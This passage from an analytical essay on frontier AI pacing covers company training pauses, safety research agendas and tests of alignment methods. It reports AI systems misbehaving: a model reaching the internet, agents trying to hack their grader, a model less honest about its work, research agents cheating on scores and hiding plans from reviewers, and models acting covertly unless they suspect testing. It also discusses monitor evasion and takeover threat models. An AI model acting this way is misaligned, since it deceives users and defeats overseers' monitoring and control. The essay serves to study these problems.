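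OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of capability, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. The measure suits pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, better than reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still build a considerably more dangerous model.

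OpenAI announced no new pause that day. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. It promised to publish its perplexity scores over time, although competitors could learn from them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness makes pacing easier to sustain. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman admitted the proposal was "not a natural position" for him and that its details would matter a great deal.

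The table sets the main acts of restraint beside what each company kept doing.

| What stopped | For how long | Reason given | Known cost | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Delayed research; more computing for monitoring | Other research, much of it by AI agents |
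| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, August | Until 28 August | Same | A later start | Smaller training runs |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, August | Several weeks for the environments | Alignment and security | Not disclosed | Other training |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A model reached the internet | "A real competitive cost" | Sales of released models |
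| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported | The model exceeded its limits in tests | Lost sales, amount unknown | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November to January | At least six weeks | Higher standards for alignment and security | A later model | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all its progress, they would have used up roughly half to 70% of a lead of five to eight weeks. The true share must be lower because the first pause covered only part of its training. Both companies chose pauses that fit within a front-runner's typical lead and were far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

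### What the two governments want

None of these pauses was legally binding, and the US government has shown little interest in making them so. In mid-September, President Trump rejected guardrails for AI, saying that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, 2026). Later that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026). His administration brokered the White House Accord, but the accord is voluntary and covers safety controls and audits rather than the pace of development.

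On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence. This was the nearest thing to a reply to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei welcomed the announcement. Beijing's statement called the talks simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune (2026). Neither measure requires either country to slow down, but both would help if the two governments later wanted an agreement.

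China regulates AI products. Rules on services that imitate human interaction took effect in July, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some of their humanlike agents to comply. These rules govern how companies offer AI to the public and don't limit how capable a model may be. Chinese developers are also behind, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, being behind makes a state less willing to hold back.

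Amodei wants Washington to negotiate with China and to keep its export controls on advanced chips. These aims only partly conflict. If the leader pauses for longer than its lead, the pause gains more time when the rival is slower, so chip controls could let the United States hold back at less of a disadvantage. But they could also convince Beijing that American restraint is meant to keep China behind, which would make a lasting agreement harder to establish.

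Even if Mowshowitz is right that the American lead leaves room for much more caution, a company can't use that room alone. To slow down by several months without losing its place, it needs its American competitors to slow down too, and only a law or an agreement that the government permits could ensure that.

### Testing the race to the top

Amodei's alternative to waiting for governments is the race to the top, and he describes several ways it is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and shares analyses of risk that help the public judge the whole industry. It also uses the competition for staff. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers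 and the media sometimes have the same effect.

Nobody outside the companies can check the story about recruits, and Mowshowitz doubts that recruits are always sincere. He points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so its rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

The events of 2026 offer a better test. Embedded evaluators are the clearest success. Anthropic promised to admit them, OpenAI promised the same within days, and the White House Accord then recommended similar steps to the industry. Limited release may be another success. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability, and in September OpenAI restricted Astra's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios (2026) reported. Google restricted early access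 to Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI and Google may have been copying Anthropic, but each also had a dangerous product and may have decided independently to restrict access.

Pauses in training spread much less. OpenAI stopped first, after an accident. Anthropic delayed its own pretraining three months later but gave different reasons, and OpenAI replied the same day without announcing a delay. Weaker promises have also spread, since Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause the year after OpenAI made its own exception.

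The difference in how much each measure slows a company probably explains most of this. Admitting an evaluator or limiting access to a hacking tool slows it only a little, while delaying a training run slows it a lot. Visibility also matters, because recruits, customers and journalists can see whether a company has evaluators but not how fast it is improving its unreleased models, so they can't reward it for going slower.

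Companies may only partly implement even the practices that are easy to adopt. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access of an employee, because they also have trade secrets to protect. A company can quickly announce the same practice as a rival, but carrying it out takes longer and is harder for outsiders to verify.

Amodei seems to accept part of this. In November he proposed federal legislation, including speed limits, arguing that nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Judging by the record so far, the race to the top has made the industry somewhat more careful but not noticeably slower.

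### Why did they hold back?

Accidents explain much of why OpenAI paused. The August pauses followed the Hugging Face incident, and the September pause began when a model reached the internet. But OpenAI could have fixed the leak and carried on. Instead it held up its largest run while it collected evidence about alignment, which suggests it wanted to do more than repair the damage. Its written rules also seem to have had some influence, since it apparently didn't try to use the exception it had given itself in 2025.

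The same explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's delay in November, if Amodei is right that no incident caused it. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be ready to spend its computing power on the later stages of training, which would make the "pause" a normal part of the cycle. Other commenters replied that faking a pause would be a foolish risk, because an employee would probably expose it and the company would lose its reputation for a very small gain.

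Outsiders can't settle this from the announcement. They would need to know when Anthropic had originally planned to start and how it was using its chips in December. January will provide a modest clue, because Amodei has said that the delay will continue if security isn't good enough. An extension would be hard to explain as part of a normal schedule, though a start on time would fit either explanation.

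Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought that Anthropic was behaving exactly as a worried but competitive company should. Suppose it believes that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if anyone else does. Stopping for good would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points, unless the extra time made a rival's AI that much more likely to go well. A delay short enough to keep Anthropic in the lead would avoid that loss. Anthropic would therefore ask everyone to slow down, refuse to stop alone, and hold back for a few weeks when its lead allowed, which is roughly what it has done. The weak point is the 20-point difference, since almost any company can persuade itself that it is the careful one. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that Amodei promises to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely, but doesn't explain why he expects to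 notice in time.

Anthropic may also have had a less flattering, financial motive for the delay. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company had ever raised in a listing, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. Announcing a delay then couldn't raise the price investors had already paid, and a later model is not good news for them. His September essay, published before the sale, might have helped by making Anthropic look responsible, but it also showed investors that he wanted the industry to grow more slowly. The timing therefore proves very little. Knowing whether Anthropic had settled on the delay before it sold the shares would be more informative, but Amodei writes only that the company decided "recently".

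Another concern is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Amodei mentions that critics have accused Anthropic of it. The suspicion is reasonable, because limiting the pace of the whole industry would tend to preserve the companies' ranking at the time the limit began. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI similarly wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

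Both a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma and a self-interested one would ask for a rule that binds everyone. Their requests would differ only where a rule would hurt the company proposing it. Amodei does fairly well on that test. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm their carelessness causes, even when they have obeyed every regulation. He would also let a regulator block the release of any model that proved too dangerous, including Anthropic's.

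## What a constructive safety research programme must contain

OpenAI could end its September 2026 pause because its engineers knew what they had to repair. A developer that pauses out of a general fear of losing control has no specific problem to repair and no way to tell when its work is finished.

A warning changes what a rival fears only if the rival believes it, but a rival who doubts the danger may still use a method that makes careful development cheaper.

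Suppose a safety method costs a developer 10 units of profit and cuts the chance of a disaster by two fifths. A disaster would cost the developer 100 units. If the developer puts the chance of a disaster at 5%, the method lowers it to 3%. That reduction is worth 2 units, so the developer doesn't use the method. If a warning then persuades the developer that the chance is 20%, the method would lower it to 12%. That reduction is worth 8 units, which is still less than the method costs. But if researchers cut the cost to 1.5 units, the developer will use the method even if it never believed the warning.

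Warnings still help in this example, because researchers only have to bring the cost below 8 units for a worried developer, instead of below 2. But somebody has to persuade each rival separately, and one sceptic can be enough to restart a race. Lowering the cost of safety has a weakness too, since developers may use part of the gain to go faster, as they do in the models of Stafford and colleagues and of Gan.

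### What to do with the time

Amodei now thinks developers could make good use of extra time, which he doubted in 2023. One reason is that researchers can now study faults that earlier models were too weak to show.

The other reason is that the dangers have become more definite. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Anthropic already thought in 2023 that AI might one day act against its developers or help people make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It feared that detailed laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so it supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. By the time of the essay, Amodei wanted compulsory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the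 other three.

This account is a little unfair to the earlier proposals. The 2023 open letter did propose using its six-month pause to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Amodei's own career also shows that research on weak systems can prove useful later. In 2016, when AI could do very little, he and five co-authors, including John Schulman, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A year later he helped to show that people could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies later used to train their chatbots.

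Amodei's argument is stronger for deception and misbehaving swarms of agents. Researchers can imitate these faults in a weak model, but they can't watch them arise naturally in a model that isn't capable of them.

### Six requirements

For a method to help in a race, researchers have to be able to tell that it works, rivals have to be willing to use it, and it has to work on the next model as well. For a slowdown to help, the developer has to spend the time on safety and know when it can stop. A programme that does all this needs:

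- problems defined well enough to measure progress
- a low safety cost, so that rivals adopt the methods unprompted
- results that developers can share without speeding up capability
- methods that hold as systems grow stronger
- stated conditions for going ahead or stopping
- staff and computing power that competition can't take away

Reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the job, is a measurable problem. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. Researchers can count how often a system does this, so they can tell whether a new training method helps, whereas nobody can count progress towards a goal like "beneficial AI". Reward hacking still hasn't been solved, and ten years after the boat race the Hugging Face agents tried to hack their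 grader.

OpenAI is also trying to make monitorability measurable, which it defines as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out.

Training with human feedback made models more useful as well as better behaved, so companies adopted it without any agreement among them. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, by contrast, adds about 20% to the computing power needed and gives customers nothing they would notice. According to Help Net Security, the software inspects activity inside the model for every fragment of text the model produces, and passes possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI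 expects them to pause the activity. Five safeguards that each added 20% to the original computing requirement would double it. A detector that worked equally well with less computing power would therefore make restraint easier, even if it didn't make any model better aligned.

Some safety results are easy to share. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them afterwards. A rival that copies this gets better evidence after an accident but no improvement in its models. Human feedback was much harder to share, because everyone who learned the method could also build a better product.

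Training on human judgments also works less well as systems improve, because people can judge a backflip but can't reliably rate a long computer program or a proof they don't understand. Monitoring has a similar problem, and OpenAI admits that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. One of its precautions is to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that grades its answers. Otherwise, a model that lost marks for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it down. OpenAI's tests of its sandboxes (the closed environments in which it trains models) are more promising, because it uses its strongest models to attack them, so the tests get harder as the models improve. But the results would be misleading if a model could escape and chose not to show it.

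Conditions for going ahead can take the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than on critics. Without such conditions, the length of a pause depends on the judgment of whoever called it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, makes this complaint about Anthropic's November delay.

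### Five agendas compared

Researchers have been good at defining safety problems for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used a cleaning robot to illustrate what could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office onto a factory floor. Its owners might also be too busy to check most of its work. The paper suggested experiments on each problem, many small enough for a university laboratory. It did not address when a company should stop development, but in 2016 there was little development that might have needed stopping.

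In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore and drew up the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The participants also looked for research that competitors could safely do together because it would give none of them much advantage, and pointed out that rival aircraft makers already share safety information. This search for joint research comes closest to meeting the sharing requirement. But the participants could agree partly because the document only lists topics and sets no thresholds or budgets that would commit anyone to slowing down.

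Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) outlines a plan. Developers would first try to train a model to be aligned, using other AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In case that failed, they would also restrict the model's access and monitor what it did, as a company might with an employee who could be a spy. Shah and colleagues prefer methods that developers can add to their current training, because this keeps the cost down and because powerful AI may arrive soon. They also assume that capability will grow without very large sudden jumps, so that what researchers learn from one model will mostly apply to the next.

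Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks developers are building the wrong kind of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, giving a probability for each answer, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. They expect more computing power to make its probabilities more accurate. If they are right, scaling it up would make it more trustworthy, whereas scaling up an agent with the wrong goal would make it better at pursuing that goal.

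Companies earn a great deal from agents that write code and carry out tasks, and a company that sold only answers would leave this business to its rivals. Bengio and colleagues propose, as a partial solution, using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. A company could then keep its agents, though it would have to run two systems.

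None of these plans specifies what a developer must show before it continues training. OpenAI addressed this question in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 while its own training was paused. Before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, OpenAI wants structured safety documentation and ideally a full safety case. It calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of the aviation or nuclear industries.

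The guidelines contain some real conditions for stopping a run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to an urgent alert in time. The executives in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It acknowledged that this slows its releases.

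But the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, though he thinks following them fully would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice. Some of the conditions also need numbers. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (A News, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November that developers should agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

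| Requirement | Concrete Problems, 2016 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Scientist AI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable problems | Yes, with suggested experiments | Broad topics | Yes, for many parts of the plan | Partly | Yes, for training runs |
| Low safety cost | Not discussed | Not a main concern | A reason for choosing methods | Low only if the guardrail is cheap to run | High so far |
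| Safe to share | Mostly | An explicit aim | Varies by method | Probably, as a guardrail | Mostly |
| Holds for stronger systems | A concern of one problem in particular, supervision | A topic for research | Yes, if progress is gradual | Yes in theory | Partly, through repeated testing |
| Conditions for stopping | None | None | A topic for research | For single actions, not for development | Yes, but OpenAI judges them |
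| Protected staff and compute | None | None | None | None | Performance reviews, but no fixed share |

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The last row is the weakest, and OpenAI had already shown why it matters. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over the next four years. The goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person.

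In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. That month, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had never provided the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

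The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that share would be less than 7% after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI also published no schedule, so the team couldn't point to a date on which the company had broken its promise.

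Keeping such a promise would make a developer lose ground to its rivals. If capability grows in proportion to the computing power spent on it, a developer that gives 20% to safety while its rivals give nothing loses a fifth of a week's lead every week. A lead of five to eight weeks, which is typical today, would then last between 25 and 40 weeks. This probably overstates the loss, because the last fifth of a developer's computing power is likely to add less to capability than the first. But it shows why a developer in a close race would be tempted to take the computing power back from safety.

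OpenAI wasn't in a close race in July 2023. GPT-4 stayed in first place for about another eight months, and on the same assumption a lead of that length would last more than three years. So OpenAI failed to deliver on its pledge when its lead was long enough to allow it, although it couldn't have known how long that lead would hold. Its product teams wanted the same chips, and the safety team had no way under the pledge to insist on getting them.

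A stronger pledge would set aside a share of current computing power each quarter and let someone outside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, check the accounts. The commitments of 2026 instead concerned staff and project priorities. Anthropic moved staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Moving people away from the work that drives the race is better than hiring new safety staff and leaving capability teams at full strength. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to more secure systems in August. But executives made all these decisions and could reverse them if a rival released a stronger model.

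Anthropic has some protection against its shareholders. According to Tech Trenches, the company warned in its prospectus of 26 October that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its capability gains relative to competitors. It also disclosed there that it had decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. Investors received this information before they bought shares, so they have little basis for claiming they were not told.

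### When safety work also builds capability

Even if a company sets aside resources for safety research, it may use them for work that mainly makes its models more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models and finds that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. For instance, a quiz designed to test whether models repeat popular myths may mostly measure general knowledge. A company could then raise its safety scores by training a bigger model, and claim credit for safety research it hadn't done.

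The paper's remedy is to define safety research by goals that researchers can separate, in the data, from general progress. Suppose models with an ability score of 60 usually score 70 on a safety test, and those with an ability score of 80 usually score 85. If a company raises its model's ability from 60 to 80 and its safety score from 70 to 86, 15 of the 16 points gained came with the added ability, and the safety team can take credit for the remaining point.

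Some tests seem to measure something other than general progress. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, and a test that only tracked progress would be unlikely to show such a decline. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest with users about what it had done.

A safety property can still be valuable when the correlation is high. If larger models are more truthful, that is good news, but companies have no reason to make truthfulness a research priority, since they will get it anyway.

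A harder problem is that two of the six requirements, low cost and separation from capabilities, conflict. Rivals are most likely to adopt a method unprompted if it improves their products, as human feedback did, but such a method is also likely to speed up the race. A programme that required strict separation would have rejected human feedback, while one that required only low cost would accept almost any improvement in capability that made models slightly more reliable. It would be better to ask whether a method reduces the danger by more than the extra speed adds to it, though this is much harder to measure than a benchmark score. When nobody can tell, work with little commercial value, such as secure records or better tests, is the safer choice for a shared programme.

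Companies can also relabel capabilities research as safety research. Anthropic is trying out a rule that it won't use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training ends. Security and safety research is exempt if the company has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. The line is hard to draw. Anthropic is reviewing its reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment, for example, and a model that found errors in them would also help the company train a more capable successor. Companies would gain little by bending the rule when the wait is only 14 days, but they would gain much more under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

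Safety cases are open to similar abuse. Mowshowitz doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and keeps another as its real policy. Independent auditors would help, but someone would still have to decide what a good enough report contains.

### If no programme can succeed in time

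Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the whole approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their institute worked on alignment theory for many years. Its leaders then concluded that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and turned mainly to public warnings and policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence, with close monitoring of advanced chips.

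Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems by training them, without understanding or choosing the goals those systems end up with. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have reasons to take control of resources that people need. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat humanity. Those methods would face new conditions with the first system strong enough to do so, and if they failed, nobody could try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

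On this view, a constructive programme may do harm, because each partial success gives companies a reason to carry on. Mowshowitz has a milder version of this worry. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But Amodei's strategy requires that careful management and moderate caution also be enough for much stronger systems, and Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

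The usual reply is that progress may be gradual. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, developers get many chances to learn from failures that do limited damage, as the Hugging Face attack did. Shah and colleagues rely on this. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a capable system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so even a long series of successful tests wouldn't show that it was safe. That seems right about tests of behaviour. Researchers would need to understand why a model behaves well, which is the aim of interpretability, but they can't yet do this reliably.

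Another reply is that a halt might not happen. Suppose a halt has a 20% chance of happening and would certainly prevent a catastrophe, and that without one humanity has a 10% chance of avoiding it. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 28%. If a safety programme raised the 10% to 30%, it would be worth having even if it made a halt impossible, because 30% is more than 28%. But if it raised the 10% only to 12%, it would do more harm than good if it also reduced the chance of a halt from 20% to 18%. So people who agree on everything else can disagree about whether the programme is worth having because they disagree about how well it would work.

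A halt would also need its own research, because governments would have to know which systems to forbid, how to detect them, and eventually what would justify lifting the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares are prepared to wait a very long time before the ban is lifted, and hope that people might first find ways to make themselves more intelligent.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down. He calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research nebulous. But his fallback still depends on safety methods that work, because the United States would be building the technology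 with whatever methods it had.

Stated conditions for stopping would be useful to both camps. If Amodei said in advance which test results would lead Anthropic to stop, his critics could argue now about his choice and check later whether those results had occurred.

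## Tests of whether safety research delivers

Stated conditions for stopping are of little use if developers have no methods that could satisfy them. Researchers usually test whether a safety method works, and often whether it generalizes to cases they didn't tune it on. They are much less thorough in measuring what developers give up by using it.

### Ten known faults

The Anthropic paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten common faults out of language models. For each fault, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents.

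| Fault | What the model does wrong | What was new in the unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user disagrees | Repeated pushback on new questions |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in its data | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | New text games |
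| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it otherwise gives as true | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | European data-protection rules |
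| Reward hacking | Exploits a score instead of doing what the user wants | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without signalling doubt | Science questions |

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It then shared the result with the other four and tried again. The agents knew which benchmarks would be used for scoring but couldn't see the questions. They also couldn't train the small model on a stronger model's answers, so any improvement had to come from the method.

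The score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closes. A model that goes from 60% to 90% on a benchmark has closed three quarters of its gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 20% on another gets 50%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. Penalizing uneven improvement matters because agents that optimized a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalize.

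Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced almost every fault as measured by Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, questions the model under test over several turns, and grades its worst behaviour.

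A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the model resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. But Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for the cheating and ran the Petri audits, so a blind spot they share could have affected every stage.

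The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. This is fairer because the agents needed a benchmark for every failure they corrected.

### Twenty-eight human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas in total.

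On all seven faults, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea did, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake that idea. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the general capability checks and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the agents tried roughly 150 methods for a fault and learned from each, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the top score. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Researchers at frontier developers might also have had more time and stronger incentives than these volunteers, who were paid for a day's work.

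In Anthropic's headline comparison, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals, while the 85% is the average of the best methods from several automated runs. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%.

The difference in cost may matter more than the difference in scores. An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

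Another test compared 30 new runs in which the agents were given a human idea to start from with 30 runs in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, but both began by reading the same human research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

### What the fixes cost

Before accepting a method, Chen and colleagues checked the trained model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven. But instruction-following scores fell for all ten, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

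These methods passed because each check used only 200 to 300 questions, so the researchers could not confidently tell a drop from chance unless it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of the ten drops might be chance. But if the methods had no effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. Some runs shared a starting model and its baseline score, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is too generous. Customers notice when a model ignores part of a request, and a competitor might refuse a method for that reason alone.

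In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on Petri's audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure.

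The trial is a rehearsal for a time when a trusted model might align a stronger successor, but the two models were close in ability. They scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, a gap of about seven weeks' progress and well within the index's margin of error. Sonnet 5 also had only ten faults to correct, while the released model's training had to cover far more. It optimized directly for the audits that measured its success. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make models better at coding and research.

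### Training against covert behaviour

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied covert actions, which are harder to measure. A model might, for example, withhold or distort information its user needs. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against such conduct before acting, then tested them in situations unlike those used in training.

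The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The method changed behaviour beyond its training examples. Competitors could adopt it fairly easily, because it adds to their existing training and does not require a new kind of model.

But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this suspicion from the reasoning, and rarer when they added it. Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that the models improved partly because they recognized the tests.

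Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a trained model acts covertly in 0.4% of tests, and never when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes half the tests, it acts covertly in 0.8% of the rest. If it recognizes 95% of them, it acts covertly in 8% of the rest, which isn't far below o3's starting rate. As models get better at recognizing tests, the same good score becomes weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

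In their trial on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any method that made the model more likely to recognize an evaluation. But this requires developers to detect when the model recognizes one, even when its output doesn't mention it.

### Words a model doesn't write

Interpretability researchers have made some progress on this. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that make Claude more likely to use a given word later, whether or not it does. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, is named after the mathematical object that records how small changes in a system's inputs change its outputs. As the model processes a text, the lens produces a list of words at each stage of the computation.

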